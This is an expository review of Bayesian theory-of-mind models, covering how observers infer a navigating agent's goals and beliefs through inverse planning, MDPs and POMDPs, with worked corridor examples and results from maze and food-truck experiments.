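# Bayesian theory-of-mind models of how observers infer goals and beliefs from navigation

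## What does it take to read goals and beliefs from a path?

Bayesian theory-of-mind models describe mathematically how an observer can infer, from watching a person move, where that person wants to go and what they believe about their surroundings. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines theory of mind as "the ability to attribute mental states to others", and adds that those states may differ from one's own. Psychologists also call this ability mentalizing. The models cover a small part of it, inferring goals and beliefs from movement through a building, a campus or a maze.

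A person in a maze with four exits (red, blue, yellow and orange) walks down a corridor past the blue exit, looks round a corner, sees the yellow exit and turns back. An observer would naturally conclude that the person wanted the red or orange exit and thought it might be round the corner. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues showed observers a similar walk, with food trucks in place of exits. The observers judged that the walker most wanted a truck that was not there.

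The movement does not prove that conclusion. The person may have wanted blue, missed it and overshot, or headed for yellow and changed their mind, or had an errand at the corner and finished it. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a similar case, in which a woman pauses in the street, turns and runs the other way. It calls the problem ill-posed, meaning that the observations do not determine a single answer. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) still starts from that difficulty, since any finite path fits many combinations of mental states and recordings of real people's movements carry no labels for what those people believed. Even the natural conclusion about the corridor does not settle whether the person was looking for red or orange, because the steps would have been the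 same.

The problem becomes manageable if we assume that people tend to choose the actions that get them what they want most efficiently, given what they believe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the principle of rationality. It makes the overshooting story a poor explanation, because that story needs several wasted steps. The story about red needs none, so long as the person did not know what was round the corner. Efficiency here is judged by the walker's own beliefs about the layout, which may be wrong. The inference depends heavily on the assumption of rationality, and Doering and colleagues note that strongly irrational or deliberately misleading routes would break the link between where people mean to go and how they move.

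### Agent, observer and scientist

This research involves three parties that are easy to confuse. The agent moves, and the observer, which may be a person or a computer program, watches the agent and infers its goals and beliefs. The scientist builds a model of the observer.

To infer what an agent wants, an observer needs some idea of how agents behave, so a scientist's model of the observer has to include the observer's model of the agent. If that inner model is an efficient planner, the scientist is hypothesizing that observers expect agents to plan efficiently. This hypothesis could be correct even if real walkers dawdle and get lost.

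*Observing the Observer (I)* (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010) sets out a general method for scientists who study how people make such inferences. It separates a subject's perceptual model, which represents some hidden state, from a response model, which predicts the subject's behaviour. When subjects watch an agent navigate, the hidden state would be the agent's goal, and the response might be a mark on a rating scale.

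One person can also be both an agent and an observer of other agents in the same task. In a game from *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), participants steered a figure towards a treasure chest and needed an amulet to get past some of the barriers. They did not know which of several wizards had the amulet. On each turn they could either move or watch a computer-controlled figure that usually did know.

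### Bayes' rule and the price of a step

An observer starts with a prior, an estimate of how probable each explanation is before the agent moves. The likelihood is the probability that the agent would take the observed steps if a given explanation were true. Bayes' rule multiplies each explanation's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each explanation given the path. Inferring a goal this way is called inverse planning because it reverses planning, which goes from a goal to actions.

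The likelihoods come from a model of planning. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the walls, exits and agent are. An action takes the agent from one state to another and has a cost. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used in 2009, a straight step has a cost of 1, a diagonal step √2, and standing still 1. The costs stop once the agent reaches its goal, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the shortest path. Utility is how good an outcome or action is for the agent after subtracting costs. When every step has the same cost and only one exit satisfies the agent's goal, the utility of a step reduces to the negative of the distance remaining after it.

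Most of these models allow the agent to make mistakes, because otherwise a single suboptimal step would permanently rule out the true explanation. They use the Boltzmann choice rule, also known as softmax, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β rises the agent takes the best action more reliably.

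Suppose, for example, that the agent starts in the corridor one cell beyond the blue exit, where it can only go on or go back, and takes three steps on to the corner and then three steps back. A step toward its goal leaves the agent two cells closer than a step away from it would, so the utilities of the two steps differ by 2. With β = 1, the agent steps toward its goal with probability 0.88 and away from it with probability 0.12.

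If the agent wanted blue and knew where blue was, its three steps outward were wrong and its three steps back were right, so the likelihood of the whole path is about 0.001. If it instead wanted red, thought red might be round the corner, and turned back to search elsewhere when it saw yellow, all six steps were right. The likelihood is then about 0.47, roughly 400 times higher.

With equal priors, the posterior odds are also about 400 to 1 for red over blue. If nearly everyone leaves this building by the blue exit, so that the prior favours blue by 100 to 1, the odds for red fall to about 4 to 1. Orange has exactly the same likelihood as red, so only the prior or observing more steps can separate them.

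The value of β determines how strongly a wasted step counts as evidence. At β = 0.2, the same walk favours red over blue by a little over 3 to 1, and at β = 0 it provides no evidence. According to Baker and colleagues, a high β fits shortest paths very well but untidy ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths moderately well and none closely.

The meaning of β also depends on whose behaviour it is fitted to. Baker and colleagues (2017) chose the value that best fitted observers' judgements, so their β describes how reliable those observers expected an agent to be. If a scientist instead tunes β to predict the steps people actually take, it describes how reliable the walkers were.

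### What the agent can see

The red explanation worked only because the agent did not know what was around the corner. The kind of decision problem a model gives the agent determines whether the model can represent this ignorance.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, the effects of those actions, and their costs or rewards. The agent sees the whole state, so in the maze it knows where every exit leads and has no reason to go and look. An MDP can explain the walk to the corner and back as noise, or as a change of goal on the way, but it cannot represent a search.

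In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) defines a POMDP as an MDP with a set of possible observations and a function that determines what the agent observes in each state. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over states, which it updates as observations come in. For example, an agent might start by giving each of the four exits a one-in-four chance of being red, then rule one out on seeing that it is yellow. An MDP is the special case in which the agent always knows the state.

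In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) distinguish two kinds of belief about a maze. A goal belief is about which destination is at which location, and a world belief is about the layout of walls and paths. For example, someone can know every corridor of a building without knowing which door leads to the car park.

An observer who allows for the agent's ignorance must weigh pairs of goals and beliefs. Four exits can be arranged in 24 ways, so with four possible goals there are 96 combinations, before considering the walls. The observer also cannot work out the goal first and the belief afterwards, because a walk towards the corner is evidence for wanting red only to the extent that the agent thought red might be there. The model of Ying and colleagues therefore scores each goal-and-belief pair as a unit, according to how well it accounts for the observed steps.

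Sums like these are one reason why so much of the research takes place in gridworlds. A gridworld is a rectangular grid of cells in which the agent moves one cell at a time, usually up, down, left or right. With so few places and moves, a computer can often calculate the posterior exactly, and a poor prediction then reflects on the model's assumptions and not on some shortcut in the arithmetic. (This has limits. The possible wall layouts of even a small grid are far too many to list.)

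The other reason is that experimenters can control what each party sees. Pöppel and Kopp asked every participant to steer a figure through six mazes, two under each of three conditions. In the first condition, the participant saw the whole maze with one exit. In the second, the participant saw the whole maze with four exits, whose colours stayed hidden until they came into the figure's view. In the third, the participant saw a single exit but otherwise only the few cells around the figure. The experimenters therefore knew what each participant could have known, which recordings of everyday movement don't show. However, a grid omits much that a real observer would use, such as glances and changes of pace.

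### Egocentric projection

Experimenters who control what each party sees can also give the observer more information than the agent, then check whether the observer allows for the difference. An observer who shows egocentric projection doesn't allow for it, and assumes the agent shares the observer's own knowledge or beliefs, whether or not the agent could know the same things. Suppose the observer looks down on the maze and can see which exit is orange, but the agent can't. If the agent walks towards the orange exit to find out what colour it is, an observer who projects concludes that the agent wants orange.

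*The Projective Way of Knowing* presents projection, the use of one's own knowledge as a guide to other people's, as a generally useful heuristic that people often apply uncritically. If the agent knows the map, an observer who projects will get the right answer, though for a poor reason. Psychologists have found traces of this habit in adults, for example in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007).

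In neighbouring research, "egocentric" also describes a visual viewpoint. In *EgoToM*, Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) test people and AI models on egocentric video, filmed by a camera that somebody is wearing, and ask about the wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. Projection concerns whose knowledge the observer uses, so it can occur without a first-person view, as it does when the observer of the orange exit looks down from above.

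### Two kinds of test

A scientist can test these models against observers or against agents. In a test against observers, people watch a path, usually with stops along the way, and judge what the agent wants or believes. The scientist then checks whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with their answers, typically by computing a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. In a test against agents, the model predicts where people go next. The usual score is the negative log-likelihood. For each step, the scientist takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's move, then adds up the results over the path. A lower total means better predictions. A move the model rated at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, and one it rated at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

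A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 discussion. They suggest that in simple movement towards food, people may both plan efficiently and expect others to, so a single model could fit both agents and observers. In other situations, observers may assume that others act rationally when they do not, so a model could be right about observers but wrong about agents.

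Two studies by the same researchers show such a split over what the agent knows. Both compared a true-belief model, which assumes the agent's beliefs match the actual state of the world, with an uncertain-belief model, which lets the agent be unsure which exit is which. In *Satisficing Mentalizing*, Pöppel and Kopp scored both models on the steps of people who had to search for their exit. The true-belief model averaged 75.4 per path and the uncertain-belief model 50.9, where lower is better. Scores varied widely between paths, but the uncertain-belief model did better on about 81 per cent of them.

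In *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) showed recordings of such walks to observers who could see what lay behind every exit. The ranking of the models reversed, with the true-belief model correlating with the observers' answers at 0.85 overall and the rival at 0.40. The true-belief model also did better on both recordings in which the agent turned away from an exit it had just seen (0.95 against 0.30, and 0.85 against 0.62). The walkers had searched because they did not know where their exit was, but the observers mostly answered as if the walkers had known.

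## How is a goal inferred when the agent knows the map?

If the agent knows where everything is, the observer only has to work out the goal. With four exits there are four explanations to compare instead of 96, and the observer can calculate every distance before the agent moves. Early models dealt with this case. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, used one to infer an agent's goal in a simple animated world and to predict what the agent would do if its surroundings changed. The 2009 study by Baker and colleagues then compared several versions of the model with people's judgements.

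### From distances to probabilities

The observer starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. For each goal, the observer finds the lowest cost of reaching it from every square. If each step costs 1, the goal is marked 0, the squares one step away are marked 1, the squares two steps away are marked 2, and so on around the walls. A maze with four exits needs four sets of numbers. A program can instead calculate costs only for the states the agent passes through. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) does this with A*, a standard algorithm for finding the lowest-cost plan.

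The Boltzmann rule turns these costs into a probability for each step. Doering and colleagues make the probability of moving to a place proportional to exp(−β × d), where d is the distance from that place to the goal. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) use the expected cost of the rest of the journey instead of the distance, assuming the agent will keep choosing by the same noisy rule. A careless agent will probably waste steps later, so its expected cost is higher than the distance.

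Bayes' rule then combines the probabilities of the observed steps with the prior:

P(g | s₁, …, sₙ, w) = P(g | w) × P(s₂ | s₁, g, w) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, g, w) ÷ Z

Here g is a goal, s₁ to sₙ are the squares the agent has occupied, w is the map, and Z is the sum of the same product over all the goals. The observer can also update the posterior after each step:

P(g | s₁, …, sₜ₊₁, w) ∝ P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, g, w) × P(g | s₁, …, sₜ, w)

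The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to sum to one. Each posterior becomes the prior for the next step, so the observer does not need to store the path.

### A corridor with two exits

For example, suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor, with a red exit 4 steps to the left and a blue exit 4 steps to the right. The two goals are equally likely, β is 1, and utility is again minus the distance remaining after a step. A step left therefore has a probability of 0.881 if the goal is red and 0.119 if it is blue, as in the earlier corridor.

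When the agent steps left, the probability that red is the goal rises from 0.5 to 0.881. A second step left raises it to 0.982. With β = 0.3, the same two steps raise it only to 0.646 and then 0.769.

β affects how quickly the observer becomes confident in an exit, but not which exit it favours. Each step left multiplies the odds in favour of red by exp(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1 and about 1.8 when β is 0.3. Three steps at the lower value shift the odds less than one step at the higher value. Even when the agent arrives at the red exit, an observer using β = 0.3 still gives an 8 per cent chance that it wanted blue. At β = 4, a single step left makes red 0.9997 probable, so the observer would be almost certain of the wrong exit if that step was a slip.

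If the agent goes left twice and then right once, the step right cancels one of the steps left and the probability of red returns to 0.881. Only the agent's net movement matters in this corridor. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, proved a related result for path-planning in general. When an observer scores goals by the cost of reaching them, in the way that was then standard, the probabilities depend on the agent's starting and current positions, but not on the route between them. They also showed how to calculate a radius around each goal within which that goal is guaranteed to be the most probable. The rest of the path can still be useful in practice. For example, the method in *Real-time goal recognition using approximations in Euclidean space* (2023) averages over all the observed positions, which reduces the effect of a few bad readings.

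So far the agent has kept the same goal. Suppose instead that it has a one-in-four chance of switching goals before each new step. After two steps left and one step right, with β = 1, an observer who allows for switching gives blue a probability of 0.74, while one who assumes a fixed goal gives red a probability of 0.881. The first observer gives older steps less weight because the agent may have changed goals since taking them.

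### The maze experiments of 2009

In the first of three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people overhead animations of a dot crossing a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The grid had three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that the dot had to get past. In some versions the wall had a gap. The participants heard that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving toward a goal, and that they could pass through gaps but not walls. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

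The study compared these ratings with four models of the observer, which differ in what the observer expects of an agent's goals. In the fixed-goal model, the agent pursues one goal until it arrives, so the observer can explain a detour only as noise. In the changing-goal model, the agent can change its mind on the way. In the subgoal model, it can pass through some other square first, like someone posting a letter on the way home. In the heuristic model, the observer considers only the latest step and assumes that the agent wants whatever it has just moved toward. Mathematically, this is the extreme case of the changing-goal model, in which the agent can pick a new goal after every step.

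In a second experiment, 16 people watched a longer path and rated, in hindsight, which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier, marked point. In a third, 23 people watched an agent reach a visible goal from one or more starting points, then judged whether it would take a direct or an indirect path from a new one. The correlations below are between the models' predictions and people's average ratings, cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

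| Model of the observer | Goal at the current moment | Goal in hindsight | Path from a new start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic and inverse planning made similar predictions for most of the animations, because an agent that takes the shortest path to its goal is nearly always moving toward it. So although the heuristic came within 0.01 of the best model, this is weak evidence that observers hardly need inverse planning.

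The few trials with a gap in the wall are better evidence for inverse planning than the overall correlation. When the wall was solid, an agent going around it could have been heading for A or B, and participants rated the two about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, they rated B much lower for the same movement, since an agent that wanted B would have gone straight through. Once the agent was past the wall, its next steps fitted A and B equally well. Participants who had seen it go around still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the heuristic gave them almost equal ratings. If the agent then turned toward B, participants switched to B at once. The changing-goal model predicted this switch, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

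The hindsight task separated the models more sharply. The fixed-goal and subgoal models assume a single final destination, so they must predict the same answer for every point along a path, but people's answers varied. The changing-goal model reproduced this variation by combining the steps before and after the marked point.

The subgoal model did best when people had to predict a new path. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct path, whatever the agent had done before. The changing-goal model treated each earlier detour as an arbitrary change of mind and predicted more such changes. The subgoal model could apply a stopping point from earlier paths to a new situation, but enough subgoals can explain any path, including one that is merely untidy. Bayes' rule limits this because complicated goals have a lower prior probability, so they must fit the path much better to be preferred.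 Longer detours, and several paths through the same midpoint, raised both the model's probability of a subgoal and the participants' confidence in one. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) later extended the idea to whole sequences of subgoals.

Different models matched people's judgments best in different experiments, which is awkward. Baker and colleagues suggest that observers choose the kind of goal that best explains the behaviour they see. To support this, they calculated how probable each model made the paths in each experiment. The model that made the paths most probable was always the one that matched people's judgments best. The explanation is plausible, but none of the three experiments tested it directly.

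Caution is also warranted because the researchers designed the paths themselves and told participants to expect goal-directed agents. In the first two experiments, they also marked the possible destinations on the screen, which removed much of the difficulty of everyday goal inference. The results do not show whether people reach their judgements by using a theory of how agents plan or by imagining themselves in the agent's place and using their own ability to plan. The 2009 study acknowledges that its models fit either account.

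A planning-based model has also outperformed a simple heuristic outside mazes. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people inferred goals and actions from scenes of coloured blocks. The model's correlation with their judgements was 0.88, significantly higher than the heuristic's.

### What the best-fitting β means

The winning models in the three experiments fitted best with β at 2, 0.5 and 5, respectively. Participants in the hindsight task apparently expected a noisier agent, perhaps because they were told that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go. The paths in the third experiment were tidier, so the model fitted best with a higher β, which represents a more reliable agent.

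β also depends on which goals a model allows. On the same ratings in the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model had to treat every change of direction as noise, so it needed a noisier agent. A fitted β therefore partly measures how much behaviour the list of goals has failed to explain.

The fit may not determine β precisely either. In the 2007 study, which used similar animations, Baker and colleagues varied β from 0.25 to 4 in a changing-goal model, and its correlation with people's ratings stayed between 0.92 and 0.98. In the corridor, the probability of red after one step would be 0.62 with β = 0.25 and 0.9997 with β = 4. Correlation depends mainly on whether the model's probabilities rise and fall with people's ratings, and much less on how close those probabilities are to 0 or 1.

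### What a path cannot reveal

Goals that lie in the same direction are hard to tell apart. Suppose the corridor has a third exit, green, two steps beyond red. Every step left is as good for reaching green as for reaching red. After two steps left with β = 1, the posterior probabilities of red and green are each just under 0.5, and that of blue is below 0.01. The observer can separate red from green only by seeing what the agent does at the red exit or by starting with a prior that favours one of them.

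An observer can remain uncertain about a walker's goal until late in the journey. Doering and colleagues tested an inverse planner on simulated walkers with 24 possible destinations, using a prior based on each walker's earlier visits. It picked the right destination 34.8 per cent of the time after half the path, 67.7 per cent after nine-tenths and 93.1 per cent at the end. Random guessing would be right about 4 per cent of the time, so the early steps helped, but usually not enough to identify the destination.

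Goal inference can be much faster in other settings. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) applied a similar update to cursor movements, scoring each movement by its angle from the straight line to each goal. The inferred goal was correct 74.6 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path and 91.2 per cent after half. The setting probably explains part of the difference, since walkers on a network of paths often have to take the same route to different destinations.

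Equally short routes create a different problem. If an agent can move only up, down, left and right, an exit three squares up and three squares across has 20 shortest routes. The Boltzmann rule divides the probability among the good steps, so a step can count against a goal even when it lies on a shortest route there. Suppose, in an open grid with β = 1, that one exit is straight ahead and another is diagonally ahead to the right. A step forward is optimal for both. It has a probability of 0.71 if the agent wants the exit straight ahead, but only 0.44 if it wants the diagonal one, because a step to the right would have been just as good. An observer who starts with equal priors therefore gives the exit straight ahead a probability of 0.62. This is reasonable if the agent chooses at random between equally short routes. If the agent always walks straight on for as long as it can, it would take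 this step for either exit, and the observer is wrong to favor one.

Models that apply the Boltzmann rule to whole routes can make a similar error. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a person choosing between two equally good routes, one to the left and one to the right. The rule gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two more routes on the right, similar to the first, lowers the probability of going left to 0.25, although the person's real choice has hardly changed. The paper proposes a modified rule that accounts for how similar the routes are.

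An observer also cannot tell weak preferences from noisy choices by watching an agent's path. The Boltzmann rule contains only the product of β and utility, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. In the corridor, an agent with β = 0.3 and a utility of −1 per step is careless, while an agent with β = 1 and a utility of −0.3 per step hardly minds walking further. Both take every step with the same probability, so more observations will not help.

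*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses this ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake can look like an irrational player with a lot at stake. It shows that fixing the scale of the rewards removes the ambiguity, provided the behaviour is informative enough in other respects. Maze models fix the scale when they set the penalty for each step to 1. Choosing the wrong scale makes the estimate of noise wrong, but doesn't affect the estimated relative importance of the rewards.

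Fixing the scale still leaves some ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding the same amount to the utility of every available action leaves the choices unchanged. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that estimating β from biased behaviour sometimes failed to recover the true reward, because all the candidate rewards seemed to explain the behaviour equally well.

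### One map for two minds

All the distances in these calculations come from a single map, w, which the models assume the observer and the agent share. Baker and colleagues describe this as a limiting case in which the agent can perceive its whole environment. The assumption remains when a model allows for other weaknesses in the agent. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) study planning errors that an observer who expects only random noise misreads, but they still give the agent and observer the same model of the environment.

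The result about the gap in the wall depends on this shared map, because going around the wall is evidence against B only if the agent knew about the gap.

The assumption that the agent knows the map fails when the agent is searching for an exit. Suppose the agent in the original corridor wants blue but cannot tell from the middle which exit is which. It tries the left, sees after three steps that the exit there is red, and walks back to the middle. All six steps were sensible. An observer who assumes that the agent knew the corridor gives red a probability of 0.998 after the first three steps. The three steps back then cancel that evidence exactly, returning each exit to its initial probability of 0.5.

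Allowing the goal to change only partly helps. With the same one-in-four chance of a switch, the observer gives blue a probability of 0.74 after the first step back. But it concludes that the agent wanted red and changed its mind, when the agent had wanted blue all along.

The 2009 experiments could not reveal this problem because their models and instructions assumed that the agent knew where everything was. Pöppel and Kopp recorded people who lacked this knowledge, in mazes that hid the exit colours or the layout. For agents who see only part of the state, *AutoToM* (2025) replaces the MDP with a POMDP. The observer then has to calculate distances on the agent's mental map instead of the true one.

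## How is an agent's belief represented when it may be wrong?

To calculate distances on the agent's mental map, an observer has to keep that map separate from the true one. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) shows how to do this with a POMDP. An earlier model of the false-belief tests that psychologists give to children used a causal network with parameters specific to that task. The 2011 model derives the agent's beliefs from what the agent can see, and the agent's actions from those beliefs, so the model works for any layout of walls and goals. Baker and colleagues expanded it into their 2017 model.

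Both models use the same example. A hungry student leaves his office on a campus that three food trucks visit: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. The campus has only two parking spots for the trucks, and one may be empty. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The observer sees the whole campus from above, and can tell that the Lebanese truck is in the far spot and the Mexican truck has not come today.

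### Possible worlds and degrees of belief

The observer starts with a list of possible worlds, which are the different ways the trucks could occupy the parking spots. Once the student has seen the Korean truck, three worlds remain possible for him, since the far spot could hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

The model represents the student's belief as a probability distribution over these worlds. He might assign a probability of 0.2 to the Lebanese truck, 0.7 to the Mexican truck and 0.1 to an empty spot. Such a belief can be wrong by degrees. If the Lebanese truck is actually there, the student expects the wrong truck but has not ruled out the right one.

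The observer does not know these numbers and must assign a probability to each distribution the student might have started with. There are infinitely many, so in 2011 Baker and colleagues considered only those on a coarse grid. They limited desires in the same way, giving eating at each truck one of seven values from −20 to 100, on a scale where each step subtracts 1. With three trucks, that makes 343 possible combinations of desires.

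*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) uses a different grid for a puzzle in which a player looks for keys hidden in boxes. It divides the player's belief into three equal portions of probability and considers every way of sharing them among the possible worlds. For three worlds there are ten ways, from certainty about one world to an even split.

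People usually describe beliefs in words, though, rather than as distributions. Ying and colleagues connect the two with probability thresholds, which they fitted to people's ratings of sentences about the player. In their model, an agent "believes" a statement if it gives the statement a probability of at least 0.75. The threshold is 0.95 for thinking the statement "must" be true and 0.2 for thinking it "might" be. By this standard, the student who gives the Mexican truck a probability of 0.7 thinks it might be there but does not quite believe it is.

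A single belief distribution also makes many statements about the agent's beliefs true, and an observer explaining the walk would mention only a few of them. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, investigate the hypothesis that people prefer to attribute the beliefs that best explain the behaviour they saw. For example, the student also believes that the Korean truck is in the near spot, but that belief doesn't explain why he walked past it.

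### Line of sight

The student's belief changes when he sees something new. The model uses his isovist, the region containing every point in a clear line of sight from where he stands, to calculate what he can see. The isovist covers all 360 degrees, so the direction he faces makes no difference. In the experiments, the display shaded everything outside the isovist, which let observers check what the student could see at each step.

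The student updates his belief by Bayes' rule:

bₜ(y) ∝ P(oₜ | xₜ, y) × bₜ₋₁(y)

Here y is a possible world, bₜ(y) is the probability the student gives it at time t, xₜ is his position and oₜ is what he sees. While the building hides the far spot, his view is equally probable in all three worlds, so his belief stays the same. When he sees the Lebanese truck there, the worlds with a Mexican truck or an empty spot no longer match his view, so their probabilities fall to zero.

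The 2011 model relaxes this slightly by letting the student overlook something in plain view. With probability 0.1, a value Baker and colleagues chose to fit people's judgements, he gets an ambiguous observation instead of a clear one.

This updating can correct even a very wrong belief, but only if the student gave the true world some probability at the start. Bayes' rule multiplies each world's old probability by the probability of the new evidence in that world, so a world that starts at exactly zero stays at zero whatever he sees.

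### Planning under a belief

The student does not know which world he is in, so he has to choose a plan that is good on average across the worlds he considers possible. Suppose he is standing next to the Korean truck, where lunch is worth 60 to him. Lunch at the Mexican truck would be worth 100, and he likes the Lebanese truck least. The far spot is 8 steps away.

If he goes on and finds the Mexican truck, he ends up with 100 − 8 = 92. If he doesn't find it, he walks back and ends up with 60 − 16 = 44. Going on is better than eating now if he thinks the probability that the Mexican truck is there is above one third. That threshold would rise to 0.57 if the far spot were 16 steps away, or to 0.89 if it were still 8 steps away but Mexican food were worth only 70 to him.

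Walking past the Korean truck is therefore evidence about his beliefs and desires together. He may want Mexican food badly but think it fairly unlikely to be there, or he may want it only a little more than Korean food and be nearly sure it is there. In 2011 Baker and colleagues illustrated the same trade-off with Harold, who walks to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have thought it was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway.

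The student also has a reason to go and look, because what he sees may lead him to a better lunch. The model gives him no separate desire for information. Baker and colleagues imagine adding a window to the building that the student could see through but not climb through. If the window were closer than the corner, the model would sometimes predict that he goes to the window first.

Some models of planning under uncertainty would not predict this. To save computing time, Ying and colleagues use an approximation in which the agent calculates the cost of each action separately for each possible world, as if it knew that world to be the real one. It then averages the costs, weighted by how likely it believes each world to be. Such an agent may walk to a place where it expects to find something useful, but it has no reason to visit the window, because each calculation assumes that it already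 knows what is on the other side.

The student chooses actions by the Boltzmann rule, as in the goal-only models, but the rule uses expected utility under his current belief instead of distance to a known goal.

### The joint posterior

The observer now has to reason backwards from the student's movements. For a single action, the posterior in the 2017 model is:

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

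A is the action the observer saw. B₀ and B₁ are the agent's beliefs before and after it looks around, D is its desires, V is its percept (what it sees) and S is the situation, which includes the agent's position and the true state of the world.

The factors are easiest to follow from right to left, the order in which the events happen. P(B₀, D, S) is the prior probability of each combination of starting belief, desires and situation, before the agent acted. P(V | S) is the probability that the agent sees V in that situation, which depends on the isovist. P(B₁ | V, B₀) describes how the percept changes the agent's belief. P(A | B₁, D) is the probability that an agent with the new belief and these desires would choose action A. For a longer walk, the observer repeats the calculation at each step, using the updated belief as the next starting belief.

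The situation affects an agent's actions only through what the agent sees and believes. If the Lebanese truck is behind the building and the student has not seen it, its presence there cannot influence where he walks. An observer who assumes the agent knows the map ignores this restriction.

An observer's posterior over an agent's beliefs combines evidence from what the agent can see and what the agent does. When the student reaches a point from which he can see the far spot, the observer can infer what he now knows, even before he reacts. His walking past the Korean truck is evidence about what he believed earlier.

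The model limits which paths an observer can explain through beliefs and desires, because the agent's beliefs must follow from what it has seen and each step lowers the agent's utility. Of the 78 films that Baker and colleagues made in 2011, five showed a student taking the longer way round the building to check the far spot. No combination of beliefs about the trucks and food preferences makes that route efficient, so the model can treat it only as noise.

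Baker and colleagues claim only that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other. The posterior does not imply that people consider every combination of the two at once. An observer might reach much the same answer by assuming a neutral belief, inferring the student's desires from the whole path, and then using those desires to infer what the student must have believed at the start.

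### The walk past the Korean truck

In the first frame, the student has just left his office and can see the Korean truck. The observer has learned almost nothing about his tastes, and the student cannot yet rule out any of the three possibilities for the far spot.

He then walks past the Korean truck and round the building. If Korean food had been his favourite, he would have stopped, so he probably prefers at least one of the other two cuisines and thinks there is a good chance that its truck is in the far spot. At this stage, a preference for Lebanese food and a preference for Mexican food explain his path equally well.

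In the second frame, the agent has reached a point from which he can see the Lebanese truck. His belief changes at once, but the observer still does not know whether he is pleased. He pauses for one frame, and in the model this is weak evidence that he was hoping for a different truck.

In the third frame he has turned around and gone back to the Korean truck. He could have had Lebanese food with very little more effort, so he must prefer Korean to Lebanese and cannot have passed the Korean truck to get Lebanese food. The remaining explanation is that he likes Mexican best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and at first thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. People who watched the film mostly reached the same conclusion.

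The model assumes that the agent's desires about lunch stay the same throughout the walk while its beliefs change, so a change in belief can explain the turn.

The conclusion also depends on what the student found at the far spot. If it had been empty, the same walk would show that he had hoped for a truck he liked better than the Korean one, but not whether that was the Lebanese or the Mexican truck, because he would have had no chance to reject either.

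### The corridor with beliefs

The corridor from the last section gives a numerical example. The agent starts in the middle, with the red exit 4 steps to the left and the blue exit 4 steps to the right, and β is 1. This time the agent is either nearly certain of the true arrangement or nearly certain that the exits are swapped, and the observer initially gives all four combinations of goal and belief the same probability. The agent takes one step left, sees from there that the left exit is red, and takes one step back.

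| Goal | Belief at the start | Before moving | After one step left | After seeing red and turning back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | True arrangement | 0.25 | 0.440 | 0.105 |
| Red | Swapped | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.014 |
| Blue | True arrangement | 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| Blue | Swapped | 0.25 | 0.440 | 0.776 |

After the agent's first step, the observer still considers the red and blue exits equally likely to be the goal, because an agent would go left if it wanted red and knew where the red exit was, or if it wanted blue but mistakenly believed the exits were swapped. An observer who assumed that the agent knew the map would already give red a probability of 0.881.

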